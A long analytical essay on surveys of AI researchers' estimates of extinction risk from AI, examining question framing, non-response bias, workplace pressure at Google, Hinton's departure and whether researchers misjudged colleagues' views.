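|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" long-run impact of HLMI | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16% | 47% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14% | 41% |
| Inability to control AI causes extinction or disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 19% | 51% |

Grace calls the finding robust across wordings because the medians are steady. The time limit lowered the mean a little, as expected, but did not change the median. In the question about prioritising safety research, half of the respondents saw an extra example about biased AI systems, which made no detectable difference to the answers.

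The means are less consistent than the medians. The long-run question covers any extremely bad outcome, and respondents were told to assume that HLMI will exist, so their answers should be at least about as high as those to the direct questions. The mean was 9%, compared with 16% for the broadest direct question. Respondents may have given lower answers because they had to divide 100% among five outcomes instead of filling in a single blank. Proportionally, this difference is nearly as large as the one between the two date formats, but it doesn't show in the medians because so many people choose round numbers.

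The higher figure for loss of control also looks less like chance than it did in 2022. About 150 people answered each question that year, few enough that chance could explain why respondents gave a narrower cause of extinction a higher probability than the general one. The same thing happened in 2023 with much larger groups, and chance alone would produce a difference in means that large in fewer than one in a hundred surveys. The more vivid description of the catastrophe therefore probably did raise the answers.

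Even so, an effect that turns 9% into 16%, or 5% into 10%, does little to weaken the claim that many researchers saw a real risk. But all four questions ask for a percentage, and none gives the respondent another risk for comparison. They test the effect of changing the outcome, the cause or the deadline, but not the scale.

### One chance in X

Ezra Karger and colleagues (2023) changed the scale in an experiment with college graduates, not AI researchers. They published the result with their report on the 2022 forecasting tournament that Narayanan and Kapoor cite. According to AI Impacts, Karger's team first told participants how unlikely some events unrelated to AI are (the odds of dying by lightning, for instance, are 1 in 300,000), then had them write their own estimates as odds of one in X. The resulting estimates of extinction risk were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than those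 from the other way of asking.

Six orders of magnitude is a factor of a million, so a drop of that size would turn 5% into one chance in 20 million. It is like estimating that a journey will take a month and then, when asked in different units, answering about three seconds.

Unlike an ordinary percentage question, the new version listed examples of rare events and used a 1-in-X format. With the examples in view, anyone who writes 5% for extinction is saying that it is 15,000 times as likely as the death by lightning on the list. The 1-in-X format makes tiny probabilities easy to write, whereas the smallest whole number above zero in a percentage box is one in a hundred. Neither version is neutral, because a list of rare events suggests a low answer and a blank that takes anything from 0 to 100 suggests a higher one.

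Grace takes the result seriously but doubts that it undermines the ESPAI. In the FAQ she points out that someone whose real guess was 0.0001%, and who felt obliged to enter a whole number, would enter 0 or 1, and it is hard to see why they would enter 5. If 5% stands for something minuscule, she argues, answers of 10% and 50% would presumably have to be confused as well. As far as she knows, researchers have observed the effect only once, and nobody has shown that numbers produced this way are more reliable than the usual ones. She also expects people who think more about the subject to come across other rare events. If such comparisons lowered people's estimates, those who had thought most should give the lowest numbers, but they give similar or slightly higher ones.

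The reply about whole numbers counters the suspicion that respondents had a tiny probability in mind and rounded it badly. It is weaker if they had no probability in mind, because then the format helped to create the answer, as Converse and his successors would expect of people without settled opinions. Grace's last reply has a weakness that her own team acknowledges in another context. People who think a lot about AI risk may do so because they are already worried, so their numbers may not show how further thought would affect anyone else's.

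The tournament itself supplies better evidence on her side. Its skilled forecasters had practice with small probabilities and months to consider this one. Their median of 0.38% was about a thirteenth of 5%, which is a serious disagreement, but it was still far above the college graduates' one in 20 million. The AI experts, who also thought carefully about the question, stayed far above that figure too.

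A survey could easily settle how far the effect applies to conference authors by giving a random half of them the percentage question and the other half the 1-in-X version with examples. Grace and colleagues think that expertise and quantitative training might make researchers less susceptible, which is plausible but untested. A moderate fall, from 5% to perhaps 1%, would change the overall conclusions little. A fall by a factor of a thousand would mean that most of the typical answers never reflected beliefs about the size of the risk. Whatever the size of the fall, it would also be useful to compare how many people in each half answered 50%.

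### The people who did not reply

Careful wording cannot correct for an unrepresentative set of respondents. In 2023 the team wrote to researchers who had published in six leading venues instead of two, and received 2,778 responses from 18,459 working email addresses. That 15% response rate is ordinary for a large email survey, but if worried researchers were more likely to reply, the median would overstate concern.

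The organisers offered everyone $50 after a pilot showed that payment raised the response rate substantially. As in 2022, they described the topic in the invitation only as "the future of AI progress". Recipients could still guess at the contents from the organisers' names or the links to earlier surveys, though the linked pages did not feature extinction prominently. In 2022 Grace sent invitations under different combinations of logos and affiliations, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its warnings about AI. She found no systematic difference in replies, but says this was not a careful experiment.

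People who dislike a survey can also leave halfway through, but few did. About 95% of those who answered anything reached the end, and on average 96% answered each ordinary question they saw. Grace works out a worst case for the extinction questions, in which the least worried 5% all left early and the least worried 5% of those who remained skipped the question. The true median would then be the answer at the 45th percentile of the responses received, which is still 5%. About 15% of those who opened the survey left without answering anything, but they saw at most three pages, and only the third mentions extinction.

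The team also used public information to compare 369 respondents with 589 non-respondents. Researchers in industry were 61% as likely to reply as the average person invited, women 66%, people with at least 1,000 citations 69%, and people in Asia 84%. Most of these differences hardly affect the risk figures, because academics and industry researchers gave the same median and seniority had little effect. Researchers who had studied in Asia gave a higher median than others on the extinction questions, 10% compared with 5%, so more replies from them would have raised the estimate.

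These checks cover who people are, but bias could also come from differences in what they think, which nobody can look up. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Most of those surveyed did not respond, and if fewer than about 49% of them would have given it that chance, the median for the whole field would be below 5%. That nine-point difference is not very large, so the exact median is less secure than the general finding. Even if every non-respondent thought the risk was zero, about 1,600 published researchers would still have given it 5% or more.

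The 2016 round is also reassuring because its median was the same. Hardly anyone had heard of AI Impacts then, so its name could not have attracted many worried people or put many others off.

### Five per cent from people who had barely thought about it

Grace's best evidence against self-selection is that respondents who had thought little about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median probability of extinction or disempowerment as respondents overall, 5%. These respondents rated their earlier thought about the subject as "a little" or "very little". They had at most talked about it a few times, and some could not remember thinking about it at all. Only 10.3% of all respondents chose the top rating, which suggests that few were specialists in the danger.

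People who have hardly thought about a danger are unlikely to spend 15 minutes on a survey because of it. If worried researchers had answered in disproportionate numbers and pushed up the median, it should have fallen when Grace excluded them, but it did not. This is good evidence that the headline figure does not come from a small group of campaigners.

The weak-opinion view would also predict this result. A researcher who can't remember thinking about smarter-than-human machines, and minutes later puts the chance that they will end human control of the world at 5%, is very probably making up the answer on the spot. So the result that clears the survey of one fault makes this one more likely. If people who have read about the problem for years give the same number as people who have never considered it, then either the field shares a rough sense of the risk, picked up from colleagues and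 the news, or 5% is a stock answer for "probably not".

If 5% is a stock answer, that would explain why the median is so steady across wordings, years and groups. People would give the same figure for extinction within 100 years, extinction at any time and an "extremely bad" outcome. Nobody has a standard figure for how long it will take to automate everything, so those answers shift by decades when the question format changes. The 1-in-X format may have its effect by removing the stock answer.

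Some results suggest that respondents who had thought more about the subject gave higher estimates. On the 2023 extinction questions, those who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" had a median of 9%, against 5% for those who had thought little. On the long-run impact question, both groups had a median of 5%. A table in the preprint of the 2023 results shows a much bigger gap, with 71% of the first group putting the chance of an extremely bad outcome above 10%. That figure is inconsistent with the survey's totals, because it would mean almost nobody in the middle group gave such an answer, so the medians are the safer guide.

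Stock answers do not explain the high estimates. In 2023, one respondent in ten gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 25% chance, and people do not write 25% or 50% as a stock way of saying "probably not". Those respondents either believed something alarming or answered very carelessly.

### What researchers name without a prompt

In *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London put an open question to researchers, without asking for any probabilities: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team first reported on the survey in *Visions, values, voices* (2025).

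They drew their sample from people who had posted papers between January 2020 and February 2024 in four AI-related categories of arXiv, a website where scientists share papers before journals publish them. This group is broader than the conference authors and includes scientists from other fields who use AI and social scientists who study it. The team emailed 99,516 people in the summer of 2024 and offered no payment. The reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the questionnaire. The final dataset has 4,260 people, about 4% of those invited.

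Of these, 3,718 answered the open question. The researchers sorted each answer by hand into up to three of about fifty categories. Malicious use was the most common at 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Existential risk accounted for 3.4%. The researchers see this as a corrective to the attention extinction receives in the media and in policy.

The finding is compatible with a 5% median because the two surveys measure different things. A researcher who thinks AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction and is certain to spread lies can reasonably name the lies when asked for only one worry. Similarly, few homeowners would name fire as their biggest worry about their house, though most would put the chance of one above zero and buy insurance. The open question also asks about "AI", which in 2024 probably made people think of chatbots, while the long-run impact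 question asks people to imagine machines that outdo humans at everything.

The 3.4% is also a narrow count, with separate categories for worries about alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), safety in general (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%). All five add up to 12%, but that is an upper limit, because one answer could fall into several categories and many of these people did not mean extinction. Ananya Karanam, who did most of the sorting, also argues in Responsible AI UK's article on the survey that the 3% figure is incomplete, since a larger group worried about controlling future systems.

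The contrast is harder to explain for people who gave high numbers. Someone who thought AI had at least a 25% chance of leading to something like human extinction would presumably worry about that more than anything else. One in ten ESPAI respondents gave such an answer in 2023, so if the two surveys reached similar people, about 10% of the UCL answers should have been about catastrophe. The strict count is a third of that. The samples do differ, and some of the missing people may be in the neighbouring categories, or under malicious use if they were thinking of terrorists with engineered viruses. But some of the high ESPAI answers probably came from people for whom extinction was not a leading concern, which favours the view that part of the alarm in ESPAI was never felt very strongly.

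Each team has criticised the other's methods. O'Donovan and colleagues object that the ESPAI treats researchers as if they had privileged access to the future, and that asking for probabilities hides their uncertainty and leaves no room for other ideas of risk. They add that the organisation behind it focuses on existential risk. Grace replies that the UCL survey had a much lower response rate, and that its team reported no efforts to reduce or measure non-response bias and apparently dropped 20% of completed questionnaires. O'Donovan and colleagues say that they kept only people who clicked "yes" on the consent form, and they accept that some self-selection is likely. Grace's argument about sampling is stronger. The UCL team has a point about the questions themselves, since an open question can turn up a worry that nobody thought to list, though it cannot measure how likely people think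 a disaster is.

### How much of the argument they had heard

People who have never encountered the case for extinction risk can hardly have a considered view of it. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field asked 111 experts how well they knew certain terms, to measure how many had encountered that case. He had emailed 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS authors, along with about 100 doctoral students and some AI safety researchers from the fellowship where he was working. About 10% replied.

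The most important term here is "instrumental convergence", the tendency towards self-preservation on which Russell's argument depends. In Field's survey, 63% of respondents had at most heard of it, and 21% said they knew it well or fairly well. A third had at most heard of the alignment problem, or how to get AI systems to pursue what people want, though all had at least some knowledge of machine learning algorithms.

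People who knew the safety terms tended to be more worried. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight", methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off AIs that behave badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement, but his evidence is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated was only 0.23, and some of it must come from the safety researchers, who made up 9% of the sample and were both well informed and worried. Knowing a term is also different from knowing the idea. Half of the sample agreed that drives for self-preservation will emerge in advanced AI, so plenty of people who did not know the phrase "instrumental convergence" accepted what it describes.

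Field also ran a small experiment that bears on how firmly people held their opinions. He gave each person one of four short readings, which included a piece by Russell, a vivid account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner and, as a baseline, a news article that avoided the subject. Before and after reading, people rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about" (AGI, artificial general intelligence, here meant AI that does scientific research better than the best human scientists). If people had answered with whatever came to mind, a forceful argument should have shifted their ratings. The ratings barely moved, and Field concludes that people held coherent worldviews. But only 87 people got that far, about 22 for each reading, which is too few to detect any but large effects. People may also have remembered their answers from a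 few minutes earlier.

The nine statements came from interviews that Vael Gates held with around 100 AI experts in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT. Gates gave them the standard arguments for existential risk and asked what they thought. Field transcribed 42 of the interviews, used Claude, a language model, to identify the main objections, and turned the nine most common into statements for his survey. They included the claims that AGI is too far off to worry about, that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, and that people can always switch them off. Researchers who can explain why they reject an argument have at least some opinion about it, so the interviews are evidence against the idea that researchers in general had no views. But they objected only after hearing the arguments, so some may have formed their objections during the interview, just as others came up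 with a number only when a form asked for one.

According to Field, Gates also noticed that machine learning researchers preferred material written by and for people like themselves, with more technical detail and less philosophy. That fits the diarist's recollection that colleagues dismissed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as philosophy. Many researchers may have turned away from the argument because of its style, before deciding whether it was right.

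## Whether speaking was costly and colleagues were misjudged

Some researchers did accept the argument, and a few put the chance of disaster at 50% or more. Fear can explain their silence only if speaking publicly would have had bad consequences for them, and pluralistic ignorance can explain it only if they underestimated how many colleagues were worried. The evidence on these points supports the suppression view less than its supporters might expect. The best-documented pressure fell on people who criticised their employer's products, and researchers in one branch of AI estimated fairly accurately, on average, how many colleagues thought a catastrophe plausible.

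### Papers that Google wanted softened

In 2020 Google began a "sensitive topics" review of its scientists' papers, according to Reuters' *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (2020). The company asked researchers to consult its legal, policy and public relations teams before taking up topics such as face analysis or categorising people by race, gender or political affiliation. In at least three cases it also asked authors not to portray its technology negatively.

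Insurance Journal's *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020), a fuller printing of the same story, describes how the papers were changed. One was about recommendation systems, the software that chooses what YouTube shows people next. A senior manager told its authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that this did not mean hiding from real challenges. The draft raised concerns about disinformation, unfair results and political polarisation. The published paper instead says such systems can promote accurate information, fairness and diversity of content, and its authors removed every reference to Google products. Another group found that AI systems could reproduce personal data and copyrighted text, including a page from a Harry Potter novel. After more than 100 emails with reviewers, they removed a passage about the legal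 risks.

Timnit Gebru, who led a 12-person AI ethics team with Margaret Mitchell, left Google that December. Gebru says the company dismissed her after she challenged an instruction to withhold a paper on how speech-mimicking AI could disadvantage marginalised groups. Google says it accepted and hastened her resignation. Jeff Dean, a senior vice president, said her paper dwelt on potential harms without discussing efforts to address them. Mitchell was one of four staff researchers who told Reuters that the company was starting to interfere with important studies of harm, and she warned of "a serious problem of censorship".

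AI researchers at Google did face pressure over what they published, but the reported cases all concern harm that Google's products might have been doing at the time, or Google's legal exposure. The sensitive topics that Reuters named include the oil industry, China, Israel, COVID-19, religion and self-driving vehicles, but not extinction or superhuman AI. The full list had dozens of entries, so a related topic may have been on it. Still, a company has an obvious reason to worry less about a warning that concerns a machine that may exist in 2060 than about a paper on polarisation, which critics of YouTube can use against it immediately. Google already owned DeepMind when three of DeepMind's founders signed the 2015 open letter.

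A Google researcher who watched Gebru leave might have concluded that the company disliked alarming papers in general and decided not to test the limits. But three employees told Reuters that the company's policy began in June 2020, so it cannot explain why researchers were quiet in 2017. It also did not directly apply to academics, who made up 82% of the respondents to the 2016 ESPAI.

### Ridicule, and who could afford it

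People who were there say that researchers who talked about extinction mostly risked ridicule. The diarist encountered it at conferences, and the AAAI fellow's jibe at Bostrom appeared in a magazine that many people in the field would have read.

Ridicule matters more when it comes from people who also review papers and sit on hiring committees. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) gives the hypothetical example of an early-career researcher who avoids a topic she thinks is important because she expects trouble getting it past reviewers. Neither the diary nor the other first-hand accounts name anyone who lost a job, a grant or a paper for warning about extinction. That is weak evidence that nobody did, since hiring committees do not announce why they pass over a candidate. Gebru's departure became news partly because she already held a prominent job.

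Senior people who spoke seem to have suffered little for it. Stuart Russell kept his chair at Berkeley through years of warnings, though some machine learning researchers thought him out of date. Eric Horvitz held a senior post at Microsoft when he wrote about losing control of superintelligent systems. Hinton and Bengio won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, after signing the 2015 letter, but the letter was mild, so their success shows only that mild statements were safe. All these people were eminent before they spoke, so a student could not assume that the field would treat her the same way.

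A tenured professor could be more confident, but a rough calculation gives an idea of how many worried professors stayed quiet anyway. Suppose that one in ten of the 4,271 conference authors invited to the 2022 survey had tenure, which is a guess, and that they held the same opinions as the people who replied. Then about 205 tenured professors would have given an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, and about 38 at least a 50% chance. If conference authors had given fifty public warnings, the generous guess used earlier, and all of them came from these 205 professors, at least 155 would still have stayed quiet.

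On those assumptions, at least three quarters of the 205 worried professors had said nothing. If only one in twenty authors had tenure, about half of the worried professors would still have been silent. Most of them must have kept quiet for some reason other than fear of losing their jobs, perhaps because they thought the danger was small and far away. But fifty warnings would be enough for each of the 38 most alarmed professors to have given one, so it is still possible that tenured people who expected disaster spoke up and untenured people who expected it did not.

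Tenure also gives only partial protection. A tenured professor keeps his salary whatever he says, but he still needs grants and his students still need jobs, so he might stay quiet for their sake.

### Why Hinton left Google

Geoffrey Hinton left Google so that he could talk about the dangers of AI, and his explanation is the clearest statement by a leading researcher that a job had kept him from speaking freely. He had joined in 2013, when Google bought his company for $44 million, and worked there part-time for a decade. He announced his departure at 75, in a New York Times interview in May 2023. Fortune (2023) reports that he regretted his life's work because of how people could misuse it.

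Some readers took this as an attack on the company. Hinton corrected them on Twitter the same day, writing that he had left so that he could talk about the dangers "without considering how this impacts Google". According to DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023), he denied leaving to criticise Google and said that "Google has acted very responsibly". He had also told the Times that the company had been a "proper steward" of the technology.

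Hinton seems to have meant that an employee who warns the public about AI has to think about how the warning will affect his employer, and that he no longer wanted to. He did not say that anyone at Google had threatened him or told him to be quiet. Other industry researchers may have had the same concern for their employers, and most of them needed the salary more than he did. Kuran's model has no exact place for this motive, because the speaker is protecting his employer's reputation rather than his own.

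Hinton's case is weaker evidence that researchers had been hiding fears for years. He left Google about five months after ChatGPT came out. WHDH, a Boston television station, describes him as a man who had worked on Google's AI for a decade and had "since come to have concerns", which suggests that the worry was fairly new. He also hadn't pretended that his work was harmless. When people asked how he could work on something potentially dangerous, he used to answer with a line from the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, that when you see something "technically sweet" you go ahead and do it. The danger he stressed in the Times was that bad actors would use AI for bad things, rather than that AI itself would end humanity.

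### What researchers guessed about one another

If worried researchers felt alone, they would probably have underestimated how many colleagues were worried too. Michael and colleagues tested this in May and June 2022, just before the ESPAI's 2022 round. They surveyed people in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, and asked for their own opinions and their guesses at everyone else's.

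The team sought the views of the 6,323 researchers with at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years, and 327 of them (about 5%) answered. Respondents could agree, weakly agree, weakly disagree or disagree with each of 32 statements. There was no neutral option, but they could say that the question was ill-posed or that they knew too little. After each group of statements, they estimated what share of their peers would agree, choosing one of five ranges (0–20%, 20–40% and so on). The team averaged these guesses using the midpoint of each range.

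The statement that decisions made by AI or machine learning systems could plausibly lead to a catastrophe this century "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war" comes close to a public warning. Of those who took a side, 36% agreed with it, and the average guess at that share was 37%.

The table shows that result alongside some others from the conference version of the study, which Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2023) published a year later under the same title.

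| Statement (shortened) | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| AI could cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war | 36% | 37% |
| Understanding artificial general intelligence should be a priority | 58% | 56% |
| AI could change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did | 73% | 57% |
| Most published NLP research is of dubious scientific value | 67% | 48% |
| Future NLP research will be good for the world | 87% | 71% |
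| Scaling up existing methods could solve any important NLP problem | 17% | 47% |
| The field should draw more on neighbouring sciences | 82% | 53% |

Respondents badly misjudged their colleagues on several subjects, so the method could detect mistaken beliefs. It detected none about catastrophe, where respondents' guess was only one point too high, a gap well within chance for a sample of this size. The suppression view requires the guess to be too low.

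The result on dubious science looks much more like what pluralistic ignorance would produce. Two thirds of respondents thought that most work in their field was of doubtful value, but they expected fewer than half to think so. Michael and colleagues suggest that critics of the field's standards may be less likely to speak publicly, or that people see the critics they do hear as unrepresentative. NLP researchers may well have misled one another by keeping quiet about an unwelcome opinion, but that opinion was about the quality of their field's research. On whether the field was good for the world, they overestimated their colleagues' pessimism, which the team takes as a sign that pessimists may be over-represented in public discussion.

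### How much the accurate guess proves

Individual guesses could be far off even when the average guess was fairly close. On a question about government regulation of NLP, 41% agreed and the average guess was 35%, but 31% of respondents had guessed that fewer than a fifth of their peers would agree. Across the whole survey, even the group that guessed best missed by 18.5 percentage points on average. Many researchers must therefore have had a poor idea of how many colleagues worried about catastrophe, with guesses that were too high offsetting those that were too low.

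Pluralistic ignorance here would mean that worried people underestimated how many colleagues shared their concern, but Michael and colleagues do not report the guesses of worried and unworried people separately. The average guess would still have been 37% if the worried third had guessed 25% and everyone else about 44%. People more often overestimate than underestimate how many others share their opinions, but that general tendency does not establish what these people believed.

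The team also acknowledges that people who are unsure tend to guess near the middle, which could hide an underestimate. If half of the respondents expected 24% of their colleagues to agree and the other half had no idea and chose the middle range, the average would again be 37%. But the average guesses for all 32 statements ran from 35% to 73%, so respondents correctly placed the catastrophe statement among the least popular.

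The wording is a bigger problem than the arithmetic. The statement says only that a catastrophe is "plausible". One of the organisers presented the results in a post, *Survey of NLP Researchers*, and a commenter there pointed out that "plausible" might mean a chance of 1% or more to one person and merely "not impossible" to another. The organiser replied that people who tried out early versions of the survey had pushed the team towards wording that was open to debate. He also writes in the post that respondents interpreted the statement in many ways, including as a malfunction that leads to a weapons launch. Some told the team that they would have agreed if the comparison had been with something less extreme than all-out nuclear war, and others objected to the idea that AI makes decisions at all.

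A researcher could know that a third of her colleagues found a catastrophe plausible and still think she was the only person in her department who put the chance of extinction at 30%. The survey didn't measure whether researchers misjudged how many others were that worried. Its respondents were also probably better informed about their peers' views than researchers who didn't use Twitter, since 37% learned about the survey there and 76% used Twitter for research. Asian researchers made up 8% of respondents, compared with 26% of the members of the field's main society.

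The comments under the post suggest that outsiders may have been more mistaken than insiders. One reader had expected fewer NLP researchers to take artificial general intelligence seriously or consider it catastrophic, and saw the results as good news. That reader seems to have judged the field by its public silence, while people inside it could draw on conversations with colleagues.

Respondents' other answers fit the idea that many were sincere but not alarmed. Among those who expected NLP research to be good for the world, 32% also found a nuclear-scale catastrophe plausible. Respondents who held both views made up 23% of the total and nearly two thirds of those who found a catastrophe plausible. Michael and colleagues suggest reading all these answers as something between beliefs and signals, since people may agree with a statement to show which camp they belong to.

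### A famous result that few may have noticed

The 2016 ESPAI could have shown worried researchers that others shared their concern, and Katja Grace writes in AI Impacts' FAQ that the paper reporting it was the 16th "most discussed" in the world in 2017. Yet no wave of public warnings followed, which is hard to explain if researchers were silent mainly because each thought they were alone in worrying.

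Grace notes that the paper's abstract is entirely about when AI will reach various milestones and does not mention extinction risk. A researcher who read only the abstract, or a headline based on it, would have learned when his colleagues expected machines to outperform people at particular tasks, but not whether they feared extinction. Anyone who read further could have found the 5% figure, but we can't infer from the paper's fame how many did.

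Researchers who did find the result may have taken little comfort from it. A researcher who privately put the risk at 40% would have seen from the median of 5% that most colleagues were much less worried than he was.

The 2016 paper, though, makes misjudgement a less convincing cause of the silence when read alongside the NLP results. By the middle of 2022, researchers in at least one part of the field knew roughly how common mild concern was, and they were still not giving public warnings. Whether they had been better informed than outsiders all along or had learned over the years, knowing how common concern was had not been enough to make them speak.

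### How much people change their answers for an audience

An experiment on a different subject gives some idea of how much people change the opinions they state when others might see their answers. For *Political Correctness, Social Image, and Information Transmission*, the economist Braghieri (2021) asked students at the University of California, Santa Barbara, to rate from 0 to 10 how much they agreed with statements on contested topics such as the removal of Confederate statues, trigger warnings and reparations for slavery. He promised one randomly chosen group complete anonymity. He made no such promise to the other group and hinted that he might share their answers and names with other students in the study.

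The students were assigned to the two groups at random, so both groups should have held the same private opinions, and any difference between their answers came from expecting an audience. Students who expected one gave answers that were on average 0.24 standard deviations closer to the view that people on campus considered acceptable. If the standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers are spread, were 3 points on the 0–10 scale, the shift would be about 0.7 of a point.

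The published study added a second campus, San Diego. Students in the private group there read a promise that nobody, "not even the research team", would match individual answers, according to the experiment's registration (Braghieri, 2023, in *PC 3*). This guarantee was stronger than the ESPAI's, since Grace's team could identify its respondents. On the podcast *When Humans and Machines Don't Say What They Think*, the economists Fradkin and Benzell (2025) put the differences in the published study at 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations and called them surprisingly small.

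A similar effect among AI researchers would be far too weak to explain their silence. If researchers' concern follows a bell curve and an audience lowers everyone's stated concern by 0.2 standard deviations, the 48% who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance in 2022 would fall to about 40%, and the 9% who gave it at least a 50% chance would fall to about 6%. The field would not have seemed quiet if 40% of researchers had been willing to say under their own names that disaster had at least a 10% chance.

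Moderate and conservative students, whose opinions were less welcome on campus, changed their answers more in public than liberals did, and the gap between the two sides' stated views was one and a half times as large in private as in public. Worried researchers may have been in the conservative students' position, and if so, an average across all researchers understates how much they changed what they said in public. Orlando reports in *Political Opinions Under Pressure*, an article from Braghieri's university, that the students' public answers were 30% to 50% less informative than their private ones, so an audience can learn much less from what people say even when the average answer hardly changes. The measure was a statistical one of how much a student's answers reveal about his other characteristics and behaviour.

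Braghieri also paid other students to guess their peers' private opinions accurately. Given the public answers, they estimated the private average fairly well, but most did not realise that political ideology mainly determined who was hiding an opinion. In the published version, according to Orlando, students tended to take their peers' public statements as sincere unless something reminded them of the pressure to conform. A machine learning researcher at a 2018 conference where nobody mentioned extinction risk would have had no such reminder.

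The comparison with AI researchers has an important flaw, because every student in the experiment had to give an answer and the audience could only affect which answer they gave. A conference author could say nothing, which is much easier than lying and which colleagues hardly notice. An audience effect of 0.2 standard deviations on people who must answer is therefore compatible with a much larger effect on people who may stay silent. Students also had little to fear from one another beyond disapproval, whereas a researcher's colleagues could reject their next paper.

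No published survey of AI researchers seems to have varied whether people answered privately or under their own names. Grace's account of the ESPAI describes variations in question wording, payment, logos and affiliations, but every respondent received the same promise about who would see the answers. Michael and colleagues didn't vary this either. The experiment would need about 600 people in each half to have a good chance of detecting a fall from 48% to 40%, so the 738 responses of 2022 would have been too few, but the 2,778 of 2023 would have been plenty. Some researchers would refuse to answer under their own names, and the organisers would have to count those refusals as a result in their own right, because according to the suppression view the whole field stayed silent in public in the same way.

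## Whether private answers moved when public warnings became common

The years after ChatGPT offer a rough substitute for an experiment nobody has run. Public warnings became common, including from some of the field's most respected people, while Grace's team kept surveying conference authors confidentially, in October 2023 and December 2024. If the authors had long been hiding or putting off their worry, their public statements should have changed much more than their survey answers. If the new systems had made them worried for the first time, both should have become more worried.

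In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In May the Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, a single sentence that called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The open letter of 2015 had mentioned only "pitfalls". NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Daniela Amodei of Anthropic and Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind among the signers of the May 2023 statement.

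### The same 5%, and fewer people at 10%

In October 2023 the median conference author still gave an extremely bad outcome a 5% chance. The share who gave it at least 10% fell from 48% in 2022 to 38%, and Grace and colleagues report that the mean fell from 14% to 9%. The question was the same in both years. With 559 answers in 2022 and 2,704 in 2023, the ten-point drop in that share is more than four times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

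Respondents do not seem to have been reassured by the loudest year of warnings, and it would be odd if they had been. The average probability they gave to an extremely good outcome also fell slightly, as if they had moved some probability from both extremes towards the middle.

Question order may have contributed to the fall from 48% to 38%, but its effect would have to be very large to explain all of it. In 2023, half of the respondents rated everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before the first mention of extinction, which could have made extinction seem less likely. If the other half had stayed at 48%, this half would have had to drop to about 28% to bring the total down to 38%. The 2023 survey also drew respondents from six venues instead of two, but this does not explain the fall, because those who had published at NeurIPS or ICML answered much like everyone else.

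Answers to the questions that named extinction or disempowerment changed little. The mean answer to the general question was 15.7% in 2022 and 16.2% in 2023, and the mean for loss of control was 20.5% and then 19.4%. The medians stayed at 5% and 10%. Only about 150 people answered each of these questions in 2022, so a three-point change in the mean could have gone unnoticed, but a five-point fall like the one on the long-run question probably would not have.

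This result gives the suppression view limited support, because that view allows public warnings to multiply without any rise in private concern, as happened here. It also helps address a doubt about the survey. Grace's team could identify respondents, so researchers afraid to voice concern might have understated the risk in 2022. By October 2023 Hinton and Bengio had both spoken publicly, and a respondent who answered 20% would have shared that concern with eminent researchers. If many people had been understating the risk, the extinction figures should have risen. They did not, so fear probably had little effect on the survey answers, though it may have affected what researchers said publicly.

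The 2023 answers are some evidence against the weak-opinion view. Zaller and Feldman's theory implies that people answer from whatever they have recently been thinking about. Researchers had been reading about extinction for months, so their answers should have risen, yet they didn't. But it is hard to see why people with a settled estimate would lower it by a third on one question and leave it unchanged on another that asks about nearly the same thing. It also remains possible that 5% is a stock way of writing "probably not", since a stock answer would not respond to the news.

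The public record could change a great deal without the average researcher changing their mind. Grace's team collected about 21,800 authors' names for the 2023 round, and one respondent in ten gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 25% chance. If the people who did not reply were similar, about 2,200 authors held that view. If a few hundred of them signed a sentence about extinction, the field would look very different to newspaper readers, but the median answer would stay the same.

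### Thirteen years nearer

The expected date of HLMI did move. The aggregate forecast came forward by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by thirteen years, from 2060 to 2047, over the next fourteen months. Both question formats showed a shift of about eleven years, so the format effect that makes the date itself so uncertain does not explain the change.

Forecasts of particular achievements changed much less. Respondents in both years estimated when AI would manage each of 32 tasks. On average, the dates moved one year earlier, with 21 tasks moving earlier and 11 later. This is partly because most of the tasks were already forecast to be less than ten years away, so their dates had less room to move. But respondents' vague overall impressions also seem to have changed more than their detailed forecasts. Someone who had just watched a chatbot write a decent essay might move a distant date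 a decade earlier without being able to say which task would now be solved sooner.

Of the three views, only the one that concern was sincere but distant depends on the expected date of HLMI having moved closer. It did, though how much this explains the warnings is a separate question. The 2022 aggregate forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2060, and the 2023 forecast moved those dates to 2027 and 2047. Linear interpolation puts the chance of HLMI within twenty years at about 27% in the 2022 forecast and 42% in the 2023 forecast. If 5% of futures in which HLMI arrives by then end extremely badly, the risk over the next twenty years rose from 1.3% to 2.1%.

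The rise from 1.3% to 2.1% is an increase of more than half, but a researcher who kept quiet at 1.3% would probably keep quiet at 2.1% too. The distance explanation works better for people whose forecast dates moved much further than the average, as Bengio's did. Nobody knows whether he was typical of those who spoke publicly.
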